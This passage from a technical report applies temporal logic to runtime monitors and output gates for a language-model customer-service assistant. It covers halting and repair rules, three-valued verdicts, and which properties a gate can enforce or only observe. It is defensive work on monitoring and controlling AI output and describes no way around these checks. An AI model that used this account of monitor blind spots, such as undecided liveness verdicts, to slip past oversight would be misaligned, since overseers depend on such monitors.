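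The clean trace satisfies every formula, in most cases because the trigger never occurs. A test suite of only clean runs would therefore barely test the shop's halting and repair rules. The repaired trace violates only the permanent-halt formula.

In the retry trace, the gate behaves safely throughout. It releases nothing after step 0 and stays halted from step 2, but the customer never gets another reply. If the gate had escalated at step 4 and stopped retrying, both formulas that allow escalation would hold, and so would the limit of two attempts. The formulas that require *repaired* would still fail.

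### When halting and repair conflict

Each of the following four rules is reasonable by itself:

G(*violation* → X *halted*)

G(*halted* → X *halted*)

G(*violation* → F *repaired*)

G(*repaired* → (¬*halted* ∧ ¬*violation*))

A violation halts the gate, a halt is permanent, and every violation eventually leads to a successful repair. The shop considers a repair successful when the replacement did not fail the check and the gate is back in service.

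Suppose a trace satisfies all four and contains a violation at step i.

1. By the first rule, the gate is halted at step i + 1, and by the second it is halted at every later step.
2. By the third rule, *repaired* is true at step i or later.
3. It can't be true at step i, because the last rule excludes *repaired* at a step with a violation.
4. It can't be true after step i either, because the gate is halted at all those steps and the last rule excludes that too.

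So only traces without any violation satisfy the whole set. The model can always generate a candidate that fails, so no gate can guarantee that these rules will be satisfied.

An ordinary consistency check won't find the problem. Xiao and colleagues call a contract consistent if at least one behaviour complies with it, and the clean trace complies with all four rules. The designer also has to check whether any trace can satisfy all four rules and F *violation* together, and here none can. The same test is worth repeating for the trigger of every rule in a set, since a rule whose trigger can never occur without a breach is almost certainly a mistake.

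The conflict is also hard to spot in a log. Once a violation occurs, no continuation can satisfy all four rules, so the steps up to that point form a bad prefix for the rules together, even though no individual rule has failed at that step. If the gate then halts and stays halted, it breaks the third rule. Because that rule is a liveness property, a monitor that checks the rules one by one detects no failure while the run continues.

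The shop can resolve the conflict by replacing the permanent halt with one that lasts until repair, so that the repaired trace satisfies every rule. If the halt has to be permanent, the shop can change the third rule to allow escalation as an alternative to repair, as in G(*violation* → F(*repaired* ∨ *escalated*)). The gate then sends no more output, and a member of staff takes over. Allowing *repaired* during a halt would also remove the contradiction, but it wouldn't help the customer, because the gate could never deliver the replacement.

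The rules conflict only because the third one requires a repair after every violation. If it were G(*repair* → F *repaired*) instead, the gate could halt permanently without starting a repair and still satisfy all four rules.

### A liveness formula presented as a safety invariant

A published medical protocol shows how easily the two kinds of property get mixed up. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, built a framework that leads a language model through a consultation in Traditional Chinese Medicine. A state machine with nine states controls the consultation, including states for collecting information, prescribing, reviewing and aborting. The program rejects any transition that the machine doesn't allow. They call this rejection a "safety invariant" and state that the deployed checks enforce two LTL formulas. In the notation used here, the formulas are

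G(*prescribe* → F(*review* ∨ *aborted*))

G((*collect* ∧ *incomplete* ∧ ¬*forced*) → X *collect*)

where *incomplete* means that the information collected scores below 0.6 for completeness, and *forced* marks cases in which a turn limit, a timeout or a similar guard moves the consultation on.

The second formula is a safety property. If the consultation leaves the collecting state too early without being forced to, the log up to that step is a bad prefix. The first formula, which the paper calls "the first invariant", is a liveness property, because a log that ends in the prescribing state can always continue with a review. It has the same shape as G(*repair* → F(*repaired* ∨ *escalated*)). In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) correctly classify a similar requirement, that a user's request eventually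 receives a final response, as liveness. They classify as safety the rule that an agent makes no investment before another agent has calculated the risk.

The name "safety invariant" does fit the rejection of illegal transitions. If review and abort are the only permitted exits from the prescribing state, rejecting all others guarantees

G(*prescribe* → (*prescribe* W (*review* ∨ *aborted*)))

This is weaker than the published formula, because a consultation that stays in the prescribing state forever makes no illegal transition. That could happen if every prescription failed the protocol's checks for incompatible herbs or excessive doses, because the program intercepts each failed prescription and has the model generate another, as in the retry trace.

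The protocol also has timeout guards, which Liu and colleagues say prevent stalls, and any guarantee of an eventual review or abort has to come from these. If a timeout always moves the consultation from prescribing to review or abort within a fixed number of steps, the protocol satisfies a version of the formula with a deadline, which is a safety property and implies the published formula. Their claim that both formulas are "enforced at runtime by construction" therefore holds for the first formula only if the timeouts work this way. Their 21 unit tests check, among other things, that illegal transitions are rejected, but that check concerns only the safety part. The main benchmark tasks end before the prescribing stage, so their results don't test this guarantee.

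The "safety" label could mislead readers of the protocol into assuming that no prescription is issued before its review. The formula allows the review to come at any later time. A rule that forbids early release would be ¬*release* W *reviewed*, where *release* stands for issuing the prescription and *reviewed* for completing its review. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a runtime monitor for agents, counts rules of this type, which require an obligation to be met before a document or other product is released, among its safety properties. Liu and colleagues' program does check herbs and doses before it issues a prescription, but the published formula doesn't express this safeguard.

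Model checking, which searches every path through a state machine, could determine whether the first formula holds. The formula would fail if a consultation could reach the prescribing state and then continue forever without a review or an abort. Liu and colleagues note that their machine is finite and could in principle be checked this way, but they leave the check to future work.

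## How is a formula checked on a trace that is still growing?

A monitor reads a run's trace as it grows, so at any point it has seen only a finite prefix. LTL defines a formula's value on an infinite trace, so the monitor needs a separate rule for what to report during the run.

### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, keep the formulas of LTL unchanged but use three verdicts instead of two. After a finite beginning u, the verdict on a formula φ is

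- satisfied, if uτ satisfies φ for every infinite continuation τ;
- violated, if uτ satisfies φ for no infinite continuation τ;
- undecided, in all other cases.

In three-valued LTL (LTL₃), the verdict on the trace so far, u, is "violated" exactly when u is a bad prefix. It is "satisfied" exactly when u is a good prefix, meaning that nothing later in the run can break the formula.

In the seven-step run from the start of this report, the verdict on the promise rule, ¬*promise* W *verified*, is "undecided" at steps 0, 1 and 2. At step 3 the order system confirms the order, and the verdict becomes "satisfied". If the gate had released the refund promise at step 1, the verdict would have been "violated" from that step on. A compliant gate can get no better verdict than "undecided" on a rule that applies to every step, because a later step might violate it. The verdict on G(*deliver* → *valid*)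 therefore stays "undecided" for the whole run, although every delivery is valid.

The verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are final, so the monitor can stop once it reaches either. The definition also requires the monitor to give its verdict at the earliest step that determines it. A gate that tests each reply before releasing it needs this, because a verdict one step late would come after the reply has been delivered.

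Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts, true and false, would be misleading. In their example, a C++ program must finish initialising before it starts any thread, written ¬*spawn* U *init*. Until one of these events happens, the monitor would have to report either a violation that hasn't occurred or a success that an early thread could still prevent.

The verdicts on a formula's parts don't always determine the verdict on the whole. Before the first step, F *halted* and F ¬*halted* are both undecided, but F *halted* ∨ F ¬*halted* is satisfied, because *halted* is either true or false at every step. F *halted* ∨ F ¬*deliver* also joins two undecided parts, but it is undecided. A monitor therefore has to keep more information than one verdict per subformula. Progression and automata are two ways to do this.

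### Progression

Progression rewrites the formula after each step. The result is the residual formula, which states what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Write s for the set of propositions true at the current step and prog(φ, s) for the residual of φ after that step. The rules follow the definition of LTL:

- prog(p, s) = true if the proposition p is in s, and false if it isn't;
- prog(¬φ, s) = ¬prog(φ, s);
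- prog(φ ∧ ψ, s) = prog(φ, s) ∧ prog(ψ, s);
- prog(X φ, s) = φ;
- prog(φ U ψ, s) = prog(ψ, s) ∨ (prog(φ, s) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

The rule for U offers two ways to comply. Either ψ holds from the current step, or φ holds there and the whole "until" formula carries over to the next step. The rules for "or" and "if … then" work like the one for "and", and two more follow from the definitions of F and G:

- prog(F φ, s) = prog(φ, s) ∨ F φ;
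- prog(G φ, s) = prog(φ, s) ∧ G φ.

The following example checks the repair-completion formula, R = G(*repair* → F *repaired*), over four steps. The first replacement fails and the second passes.

| Step | Propositions true | Residual formula, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *valid*, *deliver* | R |
| 1 | *violation*, *repair* | F *repaired* ∧ R |
| 2 | *violation*, *repair* | F *repaired* ∧ R |
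| 3 | *valid*, *repaired*, *deliver* | R |

At step 0, no repair starts, so the implication inside R is true and only R carries over. At step 1, *repair* is true and *repaired* is false, so the implication reduces to false ∨ F *repaired*. This simplifies to F *repaired*, which the rest of the run must satisfy. At step 2, F *repaired* carries over, and the new attempt adds a second copy, which the monitor merges with the first. At step 3, *repaired* is true, so F *repaired* becomes true and only R remains.

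The verdict is "satisfied" if every trace satisfies the residual formula, "violated" if no trace does, and "undecided" otherwise. Amjad and colleagues prove that this verdict always agrees with the definition of three-valued LTL, and they checked the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle. Alamdari and colleagues also use progression in the monitors they built for language-model systems, applying it to labelled steps.

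Without simplification, a gate that retried a thousand times would carry a thousand copies of F *repaired*, and for some formulas the residual can grow exponentially. Amjad and colleagues report that earlier implementations kept residuals manageable in most practical cases by simplifying after every step, though pathological formulas remain.

Simplification also affects how soon a program reaches a verdict. The formula X *halted* ∨ X ¬*halted* is true of every trace, but a program that applies only the rules of propositional logic won't detect this until it has read a step. A complete simplifier would detect every formula that is always true or always false. One way to do this is to translate the residual and its negation into Büchi automata and test whether either accepts any trace, but this is slow to do at every step.

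An incomplete simplifier can miss the conflict among the four rules from the previous section. The correct verdict on the four together is "violated" as soon as a violation occurs. The residual then includes *halted* ∧ F *repaired* as well as the four rules, but a simplifier limited to propositional logic finds no contradiction, because *halted* and F *repaired* are compatible on their own. If the gate then stays halted and no replacement passes, the monitor gets the same residual at every step and stays undecided forever.

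### A monitor as an automaton

The other method converts the formula in advance into a finite-state machine that reads the trace one step at a time and has a verdict attached to each state. The formula H = G(*violation* → X *halted*), which requires a halt at the step after any violation, needs a monitor with three states.

| State | Residual formula | Next state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *clear* (start) | H | *due* if the step has *violation*; otherwise *clear* | undecided |
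| *due* | *halted* ∧ H | *failed* if the step lacks *halted*; *due* if it has *halted* and *violation*; otherwise *clear* | undecided |
| *failed* | false | *failed* | violated |

On the seven-step run, the violation at step 1 moves the monitor to *due*. Step 2 delivers a replacement and does not contain *halted*, so the monitor moves to *failed* and stays there. If step 2 had contained *halted* and no new violation, the monitor would have returned to *clear*. The monitor has no "satisfied" state because a later violation could always occur without a halt following it.

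Here the three states correspond to the three possible residual formulas. Bauer and colleagues give a construction that works for any formula φ:

1. Translate φ and ¬φ into Büchi automata.
2. In each automaton, find the states from which it can still accept some infinite trace. Only these states count as live.
3. Make both machines deterministic, so that each finite beginning leads to exactly one state, and run them side by side.
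4. Report "violated" if the machine for φ has no live state left, "satisfied" if the machine for ¬φ has none, and "undecided" if both are still live.
5. Merge states that no future input could tell apart.

The result is the smallest deterministic monitor for the formula, and it gives each verdict at the earliest possible step. It would report the conflict between the four rules as soon as the violation occurred.

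In the worst case, such a monitor has on the order of 2^(2^n) states for a formula of length n, which is more than four billion at n = 5. Translating the formula into Büchi automata can produce exponentially many states, and making those automata deterministic can cause a second exponential increase. A better algorithm can't avoid this, because Kupferman and Vardi proved that some formulas need a doubly exponential number of states in any deterministic monitor.

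Monitors for ordinary formulas are much smaller than that. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a published collection of software specifications. Where a verdict was possible, the monitor had about as many states as the length of the formula. For larger formulas, a monitor can avoid the second increase in size by keeping the non-deterministic machines and tracking the set of states they could be in. This saves memory but takes more computation at each step.

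For a gate with a handful of short rules, the automaton is usually the better choice, since each step takes one table lookup and no verdict comes late. Progression avoids building the automaton in advance, and an operator can see from its residual formula which obligations are still open.

### Why repair completion never gets a verdict

Every step in the four-step table for G(*repair* → F *repaired*) is undecided, and a longer run would not change that. Any finite trace can continue with a successful repair and no further repairs, which satisfies the formula, or with a new repair that never finishes, which violates it.

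The verdict is therefore undecided after every finite prefix. The smallest monitor has a single state, labelled "undecided", and every event leads back to it. Progression still distinguishes R from F *repaired* ∧ R, but the last step of the construction merges the two because neither can ever lead to a final verdict. The shop wants to know whether a repair is still open, and that information is lost in the merge.

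Not every liveness property has this problem. F *escalated* is also a co-safety property, so its verdict can become "satisfied" during the run.

Bauer and colleagues call a finite beginning ugly if no finite continuation leads to either final verdict. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly beginnings, meaning that every beginning can be continued to a final verdict. Every safety property and every co-safety property is monitorable, but G(*repair* → F *repaired*) is not, because all of its beginnings are ugly.

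Amjad and colleagues compare this definition with a weaker one, which requires only that some beginning gets a final verdict, and a stronger one, which requires that every infinite trace eventually gets a final verdict. The formulas below show how the three definitions differ.

| Formula | Some beginning gets a final verdict | Every beginning can still reach one (monitorable) | Every trace gets one |
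|---|---|---|---|
| F≤3 *escalated* | yes | yes | yes |
| ¬*promise* W *verified* | yes | yes | no |
| G(*violation* → X(*halted* U *repaired*)) | yes | yes | no |
| X *escalated* ∨ G F *deliver* | yes | no | no |
| G(*repair* → F *repaired*) | no | no | no |

Only properties that are both safety and co-safety meet the strongest definition of monitorability. The third formula is neither, but it is still monitorable, because any prefix that hasn't already made it false can be extended with a violation and then an empty step, which does. A monitor can still miss some breaches of a monitorable property. If the gate halts after a violation and no replacement ever passes, the formula is false, but the verdict stays undecided forever.

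Formulas that never get a verdict are common. Bauer and colleagues used a collection of 447 specifications, of which 108 were labelled LTL and 97 were usable LTL formulas. For 43 of the 97, the monitor was a single undecided state, so it could never reach a verdict. The same article later gives the number as 44, but 43 agrees with its count of 54 monitorable formulas. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites the figure of 43 to argue that three verdicts are not enough. The formulas in the collection describe concurrent and reactive software, so the proportion may differ for language-model rules.

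### Four ways to get an answer

A designer who wants some report on repairs can change the verdicts, wait until the session ends, look only at the past, or set a deadline. The next table applies each approach to two traces from the previous section. In the repaired trace, a repair starts at step 2 and succeeds at step 3. In the retry trace, repairs start at step 2 and every replacement fails.

| Approach | Repaired trace | Endless retries |
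|---|---|---|
| Three-valued LTL | undecided throughout | undecided throughout |
| Four-valued LTL | presumably violated at step 2, presumably satisfied from step 3 | presumably violated from step 2 |
| Finite-trace LTL, applied when the session ends | satisfied | violated |
| Past-time LTL | a repair is open at step 2 | a repair is open from step 2 |
| Deadline of three steps | undecided throughout | violated at step 5 |

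RV-LTL, a four-valued LTL that Bauer and colleagues proposed in separate work, keeps the two final verdicts and splits "undecided" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated", depending on whether the formula would hold if the run stopped at the current step. For repair completion, the verdict is "presumably violated" exactly while a repair is open.

These provisional verdicts can change at any step, so they are a poor basis for an action the gate can't undo. Every repair that takes more than one step begins as "presumably violated", even if it is about to succeed, so a gate that halted permanently on this verdict would end every such repair at its first step. The verdict is better suited to a dashboard, where an operator can see how long it has lasted.

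For some formulas, the provisional verdict gives little information about the run. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that alternates between on and off, and a formula that requires it to be on infinitely often. The verdict switches with the light, though the light's pattern never changes. Similarly, the verdict on G F *deliver* would be "presumably violated" at every step without a delivery, however regularly the gate replies.

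Finite-trace LTL (LTLf) treats the recorded trace as complete. An F still unmet at the last step is violated, and a G that has held at every step is satisfied. Progression can therefore determine the verdict from the final residual formula. If that formula is R, the session complied. If it is F *repaired* ∧ R, a repair was still due when the trace ended. For formulas without X, LTLf gives the same result as this report's convention that the last step repeats forever.

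This approach gives a definite answer for every formula, but only once the session is over. The shop can use it to audit yesterday's chats and contact customers whose repairs never finished, but not to fix a repair in progress. The shop also has to define when a session ends, because the log may already have recorded a violation by the time a customer returns after an hour.

Past-time LTL replaces LTL's future operators with past ones. Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, use it for monitors because a finite trace is enough to evaluate it. The main operator is "since". The formula φ S ψ is true now if ψ was true at some step up to now and φ has been true at every step after that one. The operator O ("once") is defined from "since", and O φ is true if φ holds now or held at some earlier step. Another operator means "at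 the previous step".

The shop's promise and halting rules translate directly:

G(*promise* → O *verified*)

G(*deliver* → ¬O *halted*)

These formulas are equivalent to ¬*promise* W *verified* and G(*halted* → G ¬*deliver*). The outer G only means that the monitor tests the condition at every step. The monitor can update O *verified* with one stored bit, because O *verified* is true now if *verified* is true now or O *verified* was true one step ago.

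What past-time LTL gives up is the ability to require anything of the future. It can express that a repair is open:

¬*repaired* S (*repair* ∧ ¬*repaired*)

A monitor can give a definite answer for this formula at every step. But requiring the formula to be false at every step would forbid any repair that takes more than one step, and past-time LTL cannot require only that the formula eventually becomes false. Cohen and Peled also found that GPT-4 gave wrong definitions for some of the past-time operators, which they attribute to how little has been written about this variant. Designers who use a language model to draft the rules should check for that mistake.

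Adding a deadline changes the rule to G(*repair* → F≤k *repaired*), which is a safety property. Its monitor needs k + 2 states: one for no open repair, one for each number of steps remaining from k down to 1, and one for failure. It only has to track the oldest open repair, because a single *repaired* step closes all of them. This is the only approach in the table that gives a final verdict against a stuck repair while the customer is still waiting, but the shop has to choose k and accept a stricter rule.

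Counting steps measures time only roughly. *Monitoring of real-time properties* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2006) extends the three verdicts to timed LTL, which can refer to elapsed time. Their later article explains that these monitors are harder to build because automata for timed LTL use clocks that predict the time until the next event, as well as clocks that record the time since a past one, and a monitor cannot see future events. A gate that only needs a time limit on repairs can stay within ordinary LTL by using the *timeout* proposition from the section on deadlines.

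For repair completion, the rule that triggers action can sensibly use a deadline, and auditing can use the end-of-session check. The residual formula can supply the list of open repairs in between.

### Statistical verdicts on liveness

Fischer instead adds assumptions about the system that produces the trace. The system must be a Markov chain, meaning it moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The monitor sees the full sequence of states but needs neither the number of states nor the probabilities in advance. It does need a number p greater than zero such that every possible transition has probability at least p.

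The monitor assumes that the observed trace came from the Markov chain that makes it most likely. That chain contains only the states and transitions seen so far, with probabilities equal to their observed frequencies. Any run of the chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Fischer proves that a run continuing the observed trace satisfies the formula with probability either 0 or 1, so the monitor can answer "false" or "true". It stays undecided only if the current state is new and the trace hasn't already settled the formula.

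The answer is wrong if the real system has an exit from the group that the run hasn't yet taken. The more often the run has passed through every state in the group, the less plausible such an exit becomes. If m is the smallest number of times the run has left any one of these states, the confidence score is

(1 / (1 − p))^m.

Suppose the shop's gate were such a chain and had entered a loop of failed repairs with one recurring state. The monitor would output false for G(*repair* → F *repaired*). With p = 0.1, the score passes 100 after the run has left that state 44 times. If an exit existed, its probability would be at least 0.1, so the chance of missing it 44 times in a row would be at most about 1%. With p = 0.01, the score passes 100 after 459 failed retries.

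A score of 100 means that the trace is at least 100 times as likely under the best chain as under any chain in which the verdict could be wrong. It doesn't mean that the verdict is 99% certain. Fischer avoids assigning a probability to the verdict itself because that would require a distribution over possible systems, and engineers design systems rather than draw them at random.

This gives an answer for liveness properties, where three-valued LTL has none. With probability 1, the verdict eventually becomes correct and stays correct, and the score then grows without limit. The monitor can never confirm that the verdict has settled, so the verdict is never final, unlike the violation verdict after a bad prefix.

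Fischer tested the method on a small family of artificial chains, in which about 58% of runs satisfy a liveness formula. He estimated that percentage from sampled runs with a fixed total number of steps. Stopping each run at a score of 100 gave accurate estimates sooner than giving all runs the same length when the groups of recurring states were small. With larger groups, the method lost this advantage because each run needed many steps to reach that score.

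A language model fits the assumptions badly. If the state is the whole conversation, it grows at every step and never recurs, so the monitor can't give a statistical verdict. If the state is only the set of true propositions, states do recur, but the chance that the next replacement passes may depend on what the model has already tried. Similarly, Bauer and colleagues point out that a log of an ordinary program usually records only a few variables, so seeing the same values twice doesn't prove that the program can repeat the loop forever.

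The number p is also an obstacle, because nobody has a lower bound on the probability of a language model's rarest relevant outputs. Fischer shows that without such a bound the score can never rise above 1. A shop could still guess p and escalate when the score gets high, but for a single retry loop this amounts to limiting the number of attempts, and the shop can write that limit in LTL without assuming anything about the model.

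## Which properties can a gate enforce, and which can it only observe?

A gate checks each reply before releasing it, so it can prevent violations of G(*deliver* → *valid*) as well as detect them. Checking in advance doesn't help with F *escalated*, because no single step can violate that formula. A monitor can report an escalation, but a gate can't cause one by blocking replies.

Prevention also takes more control over the system than detection does. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) discusses a rule against sending messages after reading a file. To enforce it, designers have to find every operation that can send a message, including obscure ones. If the shop's assistant can also email customers through a separate tool, a gate on its chat replies doesn't enforce the halting rule. Schneider also requires that the controlled program cannot write to the monitor's stored state.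 An agent that can run code on the gate's machine may not meet this requirement.

### Soundness and transparency

A gate turns the sequence of outputs that the model proposes, σ, into the sequence that it releases, τ. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, say that a monitor enforces a property P if it meets two requirements:

- soundness: τ satisfies P, whatever σ is;
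- transparency: if σ already satisfies P, then τ is the same as σ.

Soundness and transparency are each trivial to achieve without the other. The silent gate described earlier is sound for the promise rule, and a gate that releases everything is transparent for every rule. No gate can be sound for a rule that no sequence satisfies, because every possible output violates it.

Ligatti and colleagues also define a looser form of transparency, in which τ may differ from σ as long as the two are equivalent. The designer chooses which sequences are equivalent, but a compliant sequence must never be equivalent to a violating one. Under this definition, a gate could correct the spelling of a compliant reply and still be transparent.

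### Gates that can only stop a run

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program when the next step would violate a policy. He derived three conditions that a policy must meet for such a monitor to enforce it.

1. The policy judges each run by itself. The monitor sees only the current run, so it can't enforce a rule that compares runs, such as a rule that replies must not depend on a secret in the database.
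2. If a partial run breaks the policy, every continuation breaks it too. The program may stop at any point, so the monitor can't let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will put it right.
3. Every run that breaks the policy already breaks it after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to reject the run at some finite step.

The last two conditions imply that every violation has a bad prefix, so a monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays a seller for a service. After the payment, a monitor can block everything the seller does except providing the service, but it can't guarantee the service because the seller may stop.

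Several monitors of this kind can run together and enforce all their policies, since cutting a run short never adds a bad prefix. Gates that drop one action and let the run continue can't always be combined this way. Suppose one gate requires a log entry before each refund, and a later gate blocks log entries that contain personal data. If the first gate passes a log entry and the second blocks it, the first still allows the refund, which goes out without a log entry. Each gate should therefore base its record on what actually left the system.

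Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, include a fourth condition, which they credit to Viswanathan, that an algorithm must be able to decide whether any finite beginning of a run complies. Their monitor can read the program's code. Without the fourth condition, a monitor with unlimited computing power could enforce the rule "the program eventually halts" by rejecting, at the first step, any program that never halts. The condition excludes this rule because no algorithm can recognise all such programs.

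LTL rules meet this condition once the gate has the labels, since every formula has a finite-state monitor. The condition can fail in the labeller, for example if a proposition is true only when a script the agent tries to run would eventually finish.

Hamlen and colleagues also show that the four conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so some policies that meet all four still can't be enforced by any monitor. Changing the program before it runs can enforce some policies that monitoring can't. In their example, the existence of a secret file must not affect an untrusted program's behaviour. No monitor can decide in general whether the behaviour depends on the file, but omitting the file from every directory listing the program receives removes the need to decide. The shop can do something similar by removing other customers' addresses from the text that the model reads.

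### Holding output back

Edit automata, the stronger monitors that Ligatti and colleagues study, can suppress a program's actions and insert their own. They can hold back an action while the program continues as if it had succeeded, then release the held actions once these form a compliant sequence. Databases similarly keep a transaction's changes provisional until the whole transaction is complete.

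An edit automaton can enforce any renewal property by holding actions back and releasing them only when the whole sequence so far complies. P is a renewal property if an infinite sequence satisfies P exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do. The empty sequence must also satisfy P, and an algorithm must be able to decide whether a finite sequence does. A compliant run is released in full, with delays, while the output of a violating run stops at its last compliant prefix.

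Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. Take the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation:

G(*pay* → F *confirm*)

A finite sequence complies if every payment in it has been confirmed. A compliant infinite run has infinitely many compliant prefixes. If a payment is never confirmed, no prefix that includes it complies, so the run has only finitely many compliant prefixes.

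The formula has the same form as the repair-completion rule, for which a three-valued monitor stays undecided forever. An edit automaton can still enforce the formula by ensuring that no payment goes out unless a confirmation follows, though it does not cause any confirmations.

This method can't enforce the rule if each payment needs its own confirmation. Suppose each new payment starts before the previous one is confirmed. Every payment is eventually confirmed, so the infinite run complies, but from the first payment on, some payment is always outstanding, so the monitor would never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues give an equivalent example in which a program opens and closes resources in overlapping order.

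### Gates in front of irreversible actions

Ray considers gates that must decide immediately. Before each action takes effect, the gate allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another, and nobody can undo a released action. His transparency requirement is also stricter. If the proposed sequence complies, the released sequence must match it at every step, so the gate can't hold an action for later.

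Ray's Theorem 1 states that such a gate can enforce a property that at least one sequence satisfies if and only if

- it is a safety property, and
- the gate can recognise its bad prefixes with the memory and tests available to it.

The theorem assumes that the labels are correct.

Ray shows that these conditions are sufficient by building a gate that blocks exactly those actions that would complete a bad prefix. His model omits blocked actions, so blocking one leaves the released sequence unchanged. A compliant sequence contains no bad prefix, so the gate never interferes with it.

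For the other direction, suppose that a gate enforces P but P isn't a safety property.

1. Some sequence x violates P without containing a bad prefix.
2. For every n, there is then a compliant sequence that has the same first n actions as x.
3. Let the model propose the actions of x in order. By the nth action, the gate has seen exactly what it would have seen in the compliant sequence.
4. Transparency requires the gate to allow the nth action of the compliant sequence, so it also allows the nth action of x.
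5. This holds for every n, so the gate releases all of x. But x violates P, so the gate is not sound.

The last step depends on the definition of soundness. Ray's formal definition requires only that the released sequence contain no bad prefix. Liveness properties have no bad prefixes, so by that definition a gate that allows everything would enforce all of them, and the theorem would be false. The last step of his proof relies on a bad prefix of x, but x has none. The theorem holds if soundness also requires every infinite released sequence to satisfy P.

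Random decisions don't help the gate. Ray shows that a randomized gate would have to allow each action of x with probability 1, so it would release all of x with probability 1.

Substitution doesn't help either, because the proof uses only the gate's behaviour on compliant sequences, which the gate must not alter. Sending failed candidates for repair may serve customers better than only blocking them, but it doesn't let the gate enforce any more properties. Schneider reached a similar conclusion about monitors that let a program try another step after a rejection.

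Ray's Proposition 1 uses the payment rule to show how having to decide immediately limits the gate. A transparent gate has to allow a proposed payment, because blocking it would alter the compliant sequence in which a confirmation follows. If no confirmation comes, the gate has released an unconfirmed payment that it can't take back. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but Ray's gate is not allowed to do this.

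### Complete replies, streamed replies and payments

Whether a language-model gate can hold output back depends on what it releases. Suppose the shop requires a reference number for every refund:

G(*refund* → F *reference*)

Here *refund* is true when a refund leaves the gate, either as a statement to the customer or as a payment, and *reference* is true when the customer gets the reference number. The gate can release the refund immediately or wait for the number.

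| Output | The gate waits | The gate releases immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reply | the statement and the number go out together, or neither does | the customer may never get the number |
| Streamed reply | the stream stops until the number is ready | the words are on the screen, and the number may never follow |
| Payment | the bank never receives the payment, so it never issues a number | the money has gone, and the number may never follow |

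The gate can enforce the rule on a complete reply as an edit automaton would, by holding the text back. While the assistant writes "We have refunded €40", another program looks up the number, and the customer sees nothing until both are ready. The gate can also hold an answer until its list of sources is complete. The customer has to wait, and the held text may go out of date. For example, an item may sell out before the gate releases a reply saying it is in stock. Ligatti and colleagues list actions whose effect depends on time among those that a monitor can't safely postpone.

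In a streamed reply, the customer sees each token, a short piece of text, as soon as the model produces it. The gate can't take back a token the customer has seen, so it is in the same position as Ray's gate. It has to release or block "We have refunded €40" before the model has produced the text that would show whether a number follows. A later correction may help the customer, but it doesn't satisfy the formula.

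Streaming doesn't rule out safety properties. The gate can enforce ¬*promise* W *verified* by blocking the token that would complete a promise, although the customer may be left with half a sentence. The labeller then has to recognise a promise from the words so far, which isn't always possible. "We will refund you" is a promise if the sentence ends there, but it may continue "if the item turns out to be faulty". Holding back one sentence at a time avoids many of these cases and delays the reply less than holding back all of it. It helps with the reference rule only if the number appears in the same sentence as the refund.

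The gate can hold a payment request too, but the bank issues the number only after it has paid. A gate that holds the request until it has the number therefore blocks every refund, including those that would have complied. Telling the model that the payment succeeded doesn't help, because the gate would have to invent the bank's response. Ligatti and colleagues describe the same difficulty with email, where a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the real answer and then decide whether to send it.

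The shop can turn streaming off, but it can't get a bank's confirmation before the payment. For payments, it can replace part of the rule with a safety property about facts it can establish beforehand, such as ¬*refund* W *verified*. The gate can still only observe the bank's confirmation, but the system can alert staff if it is late.

### Events outside the gate's control

Some safety properties are also unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Monitors like his, which can only stop the program, can't enforce this rule because the clock keeps running after the program stops. If the limit is in program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before the limit, though a shop's customer would still be left waiting. Even this limit is unenforceable under the convention that a stopped run repeats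 its last step forever, because the steps then continue past the limit.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. It compares two safety properties. The first forbids logging in for three time units after a failure, and a monitor can enforce it by refusing any login during that time. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A monitor can't enforce this one, because the violation happens when the clock ticks past the deadline, and the monitor can't prevent the tick.

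They prove that a monitor which can only stop a system enforces a property exactly when

- every violation has a bad prefix that ends in an action the monitor can prevent,
- an algorithm can recognise the finite beginnings of compliant traces, and
- the empty trace complies.

The same test separates the shop's rules.

| Rule | Kind | What completes a violation | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
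| G(*deliver* → *valid*) | safety | a delivery | yes |
| ¬*promise* W *verified* | safety | the release of a promise | yes |
| G(*violation* → F≤3 *escalated*) | safety | the third step after a violation passes and no member of staff has taken the case | no |
| F *escalated* | liveness | no single step | no |
| ¬*deliver* U *approved* | neither | a delivery, or no single step | only the part ¬*deliver* W *approved* |

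The last row shows how splitting a property into safety and liveness parts is useful in practice. The gate can withhold every reply until someone approves, while a monitor shows staff which cases are still waiting.

A program can test whether an LTL formula is enforceable before the shop uses it. If the formula passes, the automata built for the test also serve as the monitor. Basin and colleagues prove that deciding enforceability is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula, although the known algorithms may take exponential time. For formulas with time limits, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially.

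### Shields

A gate that looks only for bad prefixes may recognise a danger too late. Suppose the shop requires a reply at the step after every payment, and every reply must be valid:

G(*pay* → X *deliver*)

G(*deliver* → *valid*)

The gate controls payment and delivery, but the model's next candidate determines whether *valid* holds. A payment at step 4 doesn't complete a bad prefix, because the next candidate may pass the check. If that candidate fails, the gate must break one of the two rules at step 5, either by delivering it or by delivering nothing.

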